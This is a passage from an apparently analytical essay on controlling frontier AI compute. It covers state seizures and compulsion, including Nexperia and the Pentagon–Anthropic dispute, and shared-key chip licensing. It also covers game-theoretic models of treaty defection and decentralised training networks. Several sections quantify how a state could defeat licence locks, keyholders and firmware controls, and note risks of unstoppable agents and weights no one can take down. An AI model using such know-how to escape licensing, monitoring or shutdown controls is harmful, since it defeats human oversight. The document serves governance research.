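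On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before, out of concern that Nexperia's management would move essential technology out of Europe. The order let the minister block or reverse major company decisions for a year, but the state did not take ownership and the factories kept running. A day later the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. It then gave a custodian the votes attached to Wingtech's shares in Nexperia, so Wingtech, like Iran at Eurodif, still owned its stake but no longer had a say in the company.

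On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. Carmakers on several continents began to run short of parts. Later that month Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. China began granting exemptions in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

The Dutch authorities could decide who ran the parent company, but they couldn't make the Dongguan plant ship chips. China could stop the plant's exports, but it couldn't obtain wafers from Hamburg or put Zhang back in charge.

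The court's measures outlasted the minister's order, and both sides have since turned to their own courts. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries as part of a freeze worth about 2.14 billion yuan (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). In the Netherlands, Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm for an estimated $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). In November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to drop some of its Chinese claims (Nieuws.nl, *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan*, 2026). Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026), but disobeying it could cost the company up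 to €300 million.

Nexperia may still split. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes a search for buyers of a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the court's appointees proposed separating the Chinese operations, but the appointees deny planning to divide the company. Nexperia's Chinese arm had reportedly begun lining up Chinese wafer suppliers by the end of 2025, and a veto that rests on mutual dependence weakens as each side replaces what the other supplied.

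A seized AI cluster is easier to keep running than the Dongguan plant, because it needs electricity and repairs but no weekly delivery from abroad. An operating licence would artificially create a similar dependence on foreign supply.

### Powers to compel, and the dispute over Claude

Many governments have laws that let them give orders to companies.

| Law | What it allows | Notable use |
|---|---|---|
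| US Defense Production Act, 1950 | Putting national-defence orders first, allocating goods, demanding information | Reports on AI safety tests, 2024 |
| US All Writs Act, 1789 | A judge can order a company to help carry out a warrant | Order to Apple to help unlock an iPhone, 2016 |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act, 2016 | Secret orders to companies to maintain access to customers' data | Reported order to Apple over encrypted backups, 2025 |
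| Chinese National Intelligence Law, 2017 | Requiring organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work | Few confirmed cases are public |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act, 1952 | Orders to protect the supply of essential goods | Nexperia, 2025 |

Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that US presidents of both parties have turned the act from a tool for wartime mobilisation into one for general economic intervention. The Biden administration used it to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

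In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to go much further. Anthropic's contract prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that, according to officials, if Anthropic refused, the government might declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software anyway.

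Lawyers disagreed about whether the act extended that far. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concluded that the answer depended on what the government demanded, and that the law's ambiguities could help either side. An order to supply an existing product sooner resembles the act's ordinary use, while an order to retrain a model or sign a licence for a training run would be much more unusual.

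Anthropic refused on 26 February. The administration then chose the supply-chain designation and apparently dropped its threat to use the act, according to the legal website Lawfare. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Courts have split on whether the Pentagon could lawfully designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News,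 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

The Pentagon therefore punished a refusal without overriding it. A keyholder that can survive losing a customer might withstand the same treatment. An order under the Defense Production Act would be harder to resist, since wilful disobedience carries up to a year in prison. These two rulings also came about six and seven months after the designation, which would be far too late to stop a coup or a dangerous training run.

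### What each protection leaves out of reach

The table assumes a scheme in which at least six of nine keyholders, each in a different country, must approve large jobs. It also assumes that half of the chips are abroad and that every chip has a lock its owner can't easily remove. No such scheme exists. On today's chips, a state that seized a cluster and had competent staff could start its own job almost at once.

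| What the state does | Multi-party keys | Foreign sites | Sealed or built-in locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizes the machines | It can't renew their licences | It can't use the foreign half | It can't remove the locks quickly |
| Compels keyholders | It can't order foreign ones to sign | It can't raid key shares stored there | It can't replace a missing signature |
| Compels the chip designer | It can't change firmware that also needs the keyholders' approval | It can't make foreign owners install an update | It can't update fixed circuits |
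| Builds unrestricted chips | No protection | It can't use foreign factories | No protection |

### Seizing the machines

A state that seized the chips could keep using them until their existing licences ran out. Suppose it took 100,000 H100s just after they had received the 6.6-day allowance in Petrie's firmware design. At 40% of full speed, they could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP before stopping, less than 5% of Grok 4's training run. The state could get far more use from the allowance by running a finished model, if it could decrypt one. Generating a token with a trillion-weight model takes about 2 trillion operations, so the chips could generate about 11 trillion tokens if they were equally efficient at that work.

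One-day licences would cut both figures to less than a sixth of their size. The other founders' kill switches could shorten the wait only if the soldiers failed to block the signal.

After the allowance runs out, the state has to open the hardware. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, that would take about two weeks for rack-sized enclosures and almost three years for single-chip ones. A software flaw could cut either time to hours. Keeping half the machines abroad would also slow the state, because a training run on the other half takes up to twice as long.

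### Compelling the keyholders

A government with one keyholder on its territory needs five more signatures from abroad. It can't send police to collect them, but it can threaten sanctions or offer favours. If each of the eight foreign keyholders has an independent 20% chance of giving in, the chance that at least five do is about 1%. If each has a 50% chance, the chance of getting five rises to 36%. The delay lasts as long as at least four of the eight hold out.

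A custodian's nationality can matter more than the location of its server. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that American cloud providers store abroad, so they might be able to obtain a key share held on such a provider's server in Switzerland. A state might also compel a keyholder in secret. British law generally forbids a company to reveal that it has received an order to maintain access, and a threshold signature doesn't show who signed, so the other keyholders might never learn that the company had acted under orders.

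A keyholder under pressure could destroy its share of the key, since the other keyholders could later replace that share. This makes raiding a keyholder's office less useful, though the state might still imprison the staff.

A state can also compel keyholders to refuse new licences. If it controls four of them, it can stop every licensed chip in the scheme, including those in other countries, as soon as the current licences expire.

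### Compelling the designer or the custodian

If one company can sign new firmware, a government can bypass the keyholders by pressuring that company. The FBI tried something similar in 2016, when it obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on whether the government could compel this. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. Removing a licence check from an AI chip's firmware might take about as long, or less if the designer had kept an unrestricted version.

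Governments can also influence who runs the chip designer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later, after President Trump contacted the board. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders had considered using the Defense Production Act as leverage. The Pentagon said those discussions never happened. The act does not let a president choose a company's staff, but an official said it could force Nvidia to shift production (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). Even if those discussions never happened, Trump's claim to have persuaded the board is a reason not to leave the only firmware key with one company.

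If the locks are built into fixed circuits, the chip designer has little power over chips it has already sold. Its engineers could still explain how the locks work, which would help the state's laboratories attack them. A custodian with a full backup of the signing key is a worse weakness, because the state could seize the key in a single raid and sign every future licence itself.

A government might also prevent a company from sharing control in the first place. The United States now has an unpublished framework that works as a licensing system for AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it is uncertain whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer would need Washington's permission to join a scheme that gave allies copies of the encrypted weights.

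### Building chips without the lock

A state that can make its own chips can eventually leave any hardware agreement. Aarne and Petrie regard the delay as a safeguard, since other states could react while the new chips were in production. They note that no country has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that states could deliberately keep it that way.

How quickly a state could escape shared control by making chips without the lock depends on which parts of the chip supply chain it controls. If it had a factory and an old design that lacked the lock, it wouldn't need to develop anything. Advanced chips take roughly three to four months to produce. Nvidia's reported shipments of more than 1,000 racks a month in 2026 amount to at least 72,000 accelerators a month, so a producer on that scale could fill a cluster of 100,000 about six weeks after finishing its first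 chips. The whole process would take about five months.

The United States couldn't do this alone now, because most of the factories are in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant began making wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2025, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, a division of labour much like Nexperia's. China could start sooner, since Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC manufactures them, but with older technology and in smaller numbers. A state that had to invent a new way of making chips would probably need decades, judging by the history Barnett cites.

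A state can avoid the wait by stockpiling compute. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might build hidden reserves beforehand and refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Ansari adds that chip-making may not stay concentrated in a few places for much longer than it would take to develop and deploy the locks.

### When breaking the agreement pays

These delays help only if other states respond in time, and the prospect of a response may deter a state from trying to seize control. Aarne and Petrie model this choice for two rival blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Either bloc can keep to the agreement or secretly break it, and once the other notices a breach, both race to develop AI without limits.

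Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Winning the race is worth U(W), while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a major war or loss of control over AI. P(W|D) is the chance that the bloc that defects first wins, provided that no catastrophe happens. A bloc gains nothing by defecting as long as

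U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 for U(W), the value of winning, and 0.1 for P(doom). With these values, the agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 / (1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit falls to 56%. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) of 5% | P(doom) of 10% | P(doom) of one in three |
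|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 50% |
| 5 | 21% | 22% | 30% |

Between equal rivals, whoever moves first should have at least an even chance of winning. An agreement with a limit of 50% or less therefore can't hold, however quickly the other side detects cheating. With a P(doom) of 10%, the limit falls to 50% once U(W) reaches about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state valuing territory and resources in proportion to their size would put U(W) between 2 and 10. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between that attitude and near-indifference to further gains, and they acknowledge that their result is sensitive to this choice. Their figure for P(doom) has slightly firmer support. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, and a race without coordination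 would presumably be riskier.

If P(doom) is high enough, even a bloc that is certain to win does worse by defecting than by staying. The paper gives this condition as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality actually gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two versions agree only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the printed version is too strict, because it requires a P(doom) above 67% when 33% is enough. When U(W) is 4, it is too lenient, because it puts the threshold at 25% instead of 75%. For example, at a P(doom) of 30%, which is above the printed threshold, a defector with a 90% chance of winning would still expect 4 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 2.5, compared with 1 for staying.

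### Why binding rules may be less stable than inspections

In the model, a rule that the chips enforce may hold up worse than one that states only check by inspection, because whether a rule holds depends on how far ahead a cheating state can get before its rival responds.

Under an agreement based on verification, chips provide proof of what they have run but can still run anything. If one bloc cheats, the other can abandon the limits the same day, which keeps the first defector's chance of winning, P(W|D), close to 50%. Under binding rules, the honest bloc's chips stay locked while the cheater pulls ahead, as in the earlier case of an approver that secretly escaped. Suppose, for illustration, that P(W|D) is 55% under verification and 80% under binding rules with a software flaw that frees every chip at once. With Aarne and Petrie's other figures, defection is then worth 0.74 under verification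 and 1.08 under binding rules, so only the binding agreement fails.

This disadvantage depends on how the cheat escapes shared control. If the cheat had to open every chip by hand, it would advance slowly and the rival might have months to react. Letting the other approvers outvote the cheat would reduce the disadvantage further.

Verification is risky because it would leave both blocs with huge amounts of unrestricted compute, which they could switch to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed. The sudden race might raise P(doom). In the model, a higher P(doom) makes defection less attractive and so makes the agreement more stable. But the agreement could still fail through a false alarm or a misjudgement, and the race that followed would then be more dangerous.

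Binding rules would be better than verification if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, because no rival could respond to an inspection report that quickly. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie considered such a rapid advantage implausible and judged verification more stable overall, provided that it addressed the risks as long as everyone complied.

### Testing the assumptions

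The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, though Aarne and Petrie concede that most governments would disagree. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 61%, because a failed gamble would be less bad. A defector with a long lead might also slow down and use part of that lead to work on safety, which would reduce P(doom) just when cheating was most tempting.

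The model also covers only whether a bloc gains by defecting against an honest partner, and omits the fear that the partner is about to defect. Suppose the first defector has a 70% chance of winning, which is below the limit, and each bloc has an even chance if both defect together. With 1.5 and 0.1 for the other figures, a bloc does better by defecting if it sees more than a 17% chance that its partner is about to. If the first defector's chance of winning is 60%, that threshold rises to 58%. Faster detection therefore helps more than the basic inequality implies, because it also makes a bloc less likely to defect out of suspicion.

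Persuading a leading country to join an agreement may be harder than keeping an equal partner in one. A leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. Its rival would have to offer concessions worth more than 8% of the agreement's value to the leader, or both would have to believe that the race was more dangerous. At a P(doom) of 20%, for example, racing would be worth only 0.96 to the leader.

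The payoffs are those of states, but the leader who orders a seizure may have different ones. A head of government who expects to lose office or go to prison gains little from preserving the balance of power. If the agreement is worth 0.2 to that person and a successful seizure is worth 1.5, seizure is the better choice at any chance of success above 15%. Inspections would expose such a leader but not deter them. Only a lock that kept working after the threats had failed would delay the seizure.

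## Decentralised training networks and token voting

Several networks now train AI models on computers owned by many unrelated people and companies. Their developers hope this will prevent any single owner from controlling the models. The best known are Prime Intellect, Nous Research's Psyche, Pluralis, and Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network on which other groups run AI projects.

One company can control a training run even when the machines are spread across many sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community training over the internet from training by one large company across its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but a developer that owned all of them could start the run alone.

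### Thirty steps alone, then one exchange

In ordinary training, chips send each other updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, which is too slow to keep up. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years.

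In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues proposed a method called DiLoCo, in which each participant trains alone for up to 500 steps between exchanges. This cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Later projects also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that the company Covenant AI organised on Bittensor. It repeated these steps:

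1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it for 30 steps on its own share of the data.
2. The participant's software subtracts the new weights from the old ones. The difference is its proposed update.
3. The software divides the update into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest in each block and rounds them to two bits. It saves what it left out and adds most of it to the next update.
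4. Participants upload their compressed updates. A validator, which scores contributions, tests a sample of them and chooses which updates to use.
5. Everyone downloads the chosen updates and applies their average, so all the copies match again.

Each number kept in step 3 takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Uncompressed, it would need 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. This shrinks the update for a model with 72 billion weights from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

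When participants train separately, their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. With DiLoCo, eight participants need about 1.5 times as much compute as one to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much as one.

### The largest runs so far

The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B assume six operations per weight for each token of text.

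| Run | Weights | Tokens of text | Who could join | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience (Psyche, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (Bittensor, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight Nvidia B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Anyone with a good enough graphics card and connection | 3.1 × 10²² |

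Covenant-72B performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained Meta model from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2. Llama 2, which trained on nearly twice as much text, did better on five of the other six tests. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing among four answers.

Pluralis used much weaker machines. Its researchers report in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) that 330 outside machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, took part over 40 days, with about 60 connected at a time. For the same computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a centralised H100 cluster training a similar model. Allen and colleagues point out that the field still lacks rigorous cost comparisons, which would matter more to anyone deciding where to train.

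Reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its better answers, is easier to distribute because many computers can generate practice answers separately while a smaller group updates the model. In 2025 Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion weights. The company returned to centralised training for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

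Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. That is below every training-ban threshold in the treaty proposals compared earlier, although Scher and colleagues propose monitoring runs of that size. Epoch AI found a similar thousandfold gap in December 2025. At that time, the largest active network, which also belonged to Covenant AI, was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

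The compute used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak speed, or about 4% of the compute used to train Grok 4. Bitcoin is a more hopeful precedent for the networks, because its miners own equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier-scale run.

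### A model that nobody can take home

Each participant in Covenant-72B held a complete copy of the model, and Covenant AI also published the weights. Pluralis instead splits a model by layers and gives each contributor's machine one slice, called a stage. The machines work with unencrypted weights, so this method is much faster than multi-party computation.

Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of the outside contributors to Pluralis-8B, who could join only the five middle stages. But Pluralis itself ran every machine in the first and last stages and several in each of the others, so it could have assembled the whole model. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

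Without such a company, colluding participants could still pool their stages. Suppose a model has seven stages with 15 copies of each, about as many as Pluralis-8B had in its middle stages, and the network assigns machines at random. If the colluders own 1% of the machines, the chance that they hold at least one copy of every stage at a given moment is about one in a million. If they own 10%, the chance is 20%, and at 30% it is 97%. Extra copies keep the network running when machines drop out, but they also make the model easier to steal.

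A patient thief could instead leave and rejoin under new names, collecting one stage at a time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) proposes making stages from different times incompatible. In a simplified model, the first stage multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies the result by 12, so an input of 5 gives 120. The two holders pick a random number, say 3. One multiplies its weight by 3 and the other divides by 3, so the weights become 6 and 4 and the output is still 120. Next time they pick 2, and the weights become 12 and 2. A thief who combines the old first weight, 6, with the new second weight, 2, gets 60 instead of 120. Real stages would use large random matrices, which the holders would delete after each change.

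In tests on small language models, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the output when the researchers stored the weights precisely enough. Changing the weights every 30 seconds added about 3% to the running time. Long and colleagues also joined mismatched pieces of a model with about a billion weights and retrained the result. Restoring its performance took at least 60% of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. That would stop most hobbyists, but a state able to train the model from scratch could save up to 40% of the compute by retraining mismatched pieces instead.

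The tests were simulations on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. It can't stop colluders who hold matching stages at the same time.

Holders also lose the veto that comes with having the only copy of a stage. With 15 copies of every stage, the model would stop only if all 15 holders of the same stage switched off. Long and colleagues admit that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone host a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown.

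### How votes work on Bittensor

Bittensor pays its participants in a cryptocurrency called TAO, whose units are called tokens but are unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. The network consists of separate projects called subnets, in which miners do the work and validators score it. A validator's score counts in proportion to its stake, the TAO that it and its supporters have deposited.

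In Bittensor, one validator with more than half the stake can outvote all the others. Suppose one validator has a stake of 60 TAO and gives a miner 2 points, while nine others have 40 TAO between them and each give the miner 9. Bittensor's software takes the median weighted by stake, which is 2 because more than half the stake supports that score, and cuts the nine higher scores to 2.

Such lopsided holdings are common. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed more than 120,000 wallets in 64 subnets, using data up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

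Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, but their data come from Bittensor's public records. Wallets are an imperfect guide to power because one person may own several, and a validator's wallet may hold the stake of many supporters who could move it elsewhere. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so holdings may look different now. Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for each wallet. A large holder could evade the cap by spreading TAO across many wallets, unless the network checked people's identities.

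### Who can stop the network

In July 2024 thieves used a doctored software package to steal about $8 million in TAO. The Opentensor Foundation ran the computers that added new records to Bittensor's blockchain. Within about an hour of the first thefts, it put those computers behind a firewall and switched the blockchain to a "safe mode" that blocked transfers. This probably limited the losses, but it also showed that one organisation could halt the network without a vote. The foundation also had a large say in upgrades, because three of its employees, known as the Triumvirate, proposed them and a Senate of large validators voted on them.

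Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026, weeks after reporting its record run. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), the company alleged that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, still had authority over the network. It accused him of suspending its subnet's payments, restricting its moderation rights and selling tokens to pressure it. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves replied that he has no power to suspend payments.

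The dispute over payments is hard to settle from these statements, but anyone with enough TAO can push down its price by selling, without any special authority. The lower price reduces the income of everyone the network pays.

### Who could refuse a dangerous run

Participants in these networks can withhold their own machines, but others can take their place. On average, 24 participants were submitting updates to Covenant-72B at any time and the validator used updates from about 17 of them, so several could have left in protest without slowing the run. Training of Pluralis-8B recovered after a large group of contributors left at once. Covenant-72B's validator tested whether an update improved the model but did not check whether the model was becoming dangerous.

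The organisers had more power to refuse contributors. Prime Intellect and Nous Research decided who could join their runs. Pluralis used a central server called the Authorizer, which gave each approved machine a signed credential that soon expired. Other machines rejected any connection without a valid credential, so Pluralis could expel a contributor by not renewing its credential.

The credentials work much like an operating licence, and a network could share control by requiring six of nine keyholders to sign them. But the credential check is only software on machines that the contributors own, unlike a lock built into a chip, so contributors who disagreed with the keyholders could start another run with a version that skipped the check.

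Money also buys influence more directly than it would under a treaty. When Lui and Sun wrote, all TAO was worth about $2.1 billion. Half of it would have cost about $1.1 billion at that price, although such a large purchase would have raised the price. By comparison, the 100,000 H100s needed for a run like Grok 4's would have cost $3.4 billion at launch. A rich buyer could also ignore the vote and add machines.

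If a network had no organiser, a government would have nobody to regulate or persuade. Barnett lists distributed training among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and thinks it would be difficult to reverse. Allen and colleagues warn that combining AI agents with decentralised networks and cryptocurrency could produce agents that nobody can stop. They also note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. That could help in an emergency, because a hidden controller can still switch the network off.

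Defenders of these networks are more worried about concentrated power. Avraham and colleagues object that only a few groups can assemble the clusters needed for frontier training, and Lui and Sun want to stop a few large companies from owning the leading models. If many people had capable AI, a chief executive or head of government who misused a powerful model would face opponents with comparable tools. This is a good argument against the kind of monopoly that Forethought's joint project would create. It is much weaker when one person could cause the harm alone, as in a biological attack, because every additional user is another possible attacker.

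The argument also depends on the public's models being good enough to compete with the best ones. A model trained with a thousandth of their compute would probably offer little protection against them. If the weights couldn't be extracted, that protection would be even less secure, because users could run the model only through the network, and whoever controlled admission could cut them off.
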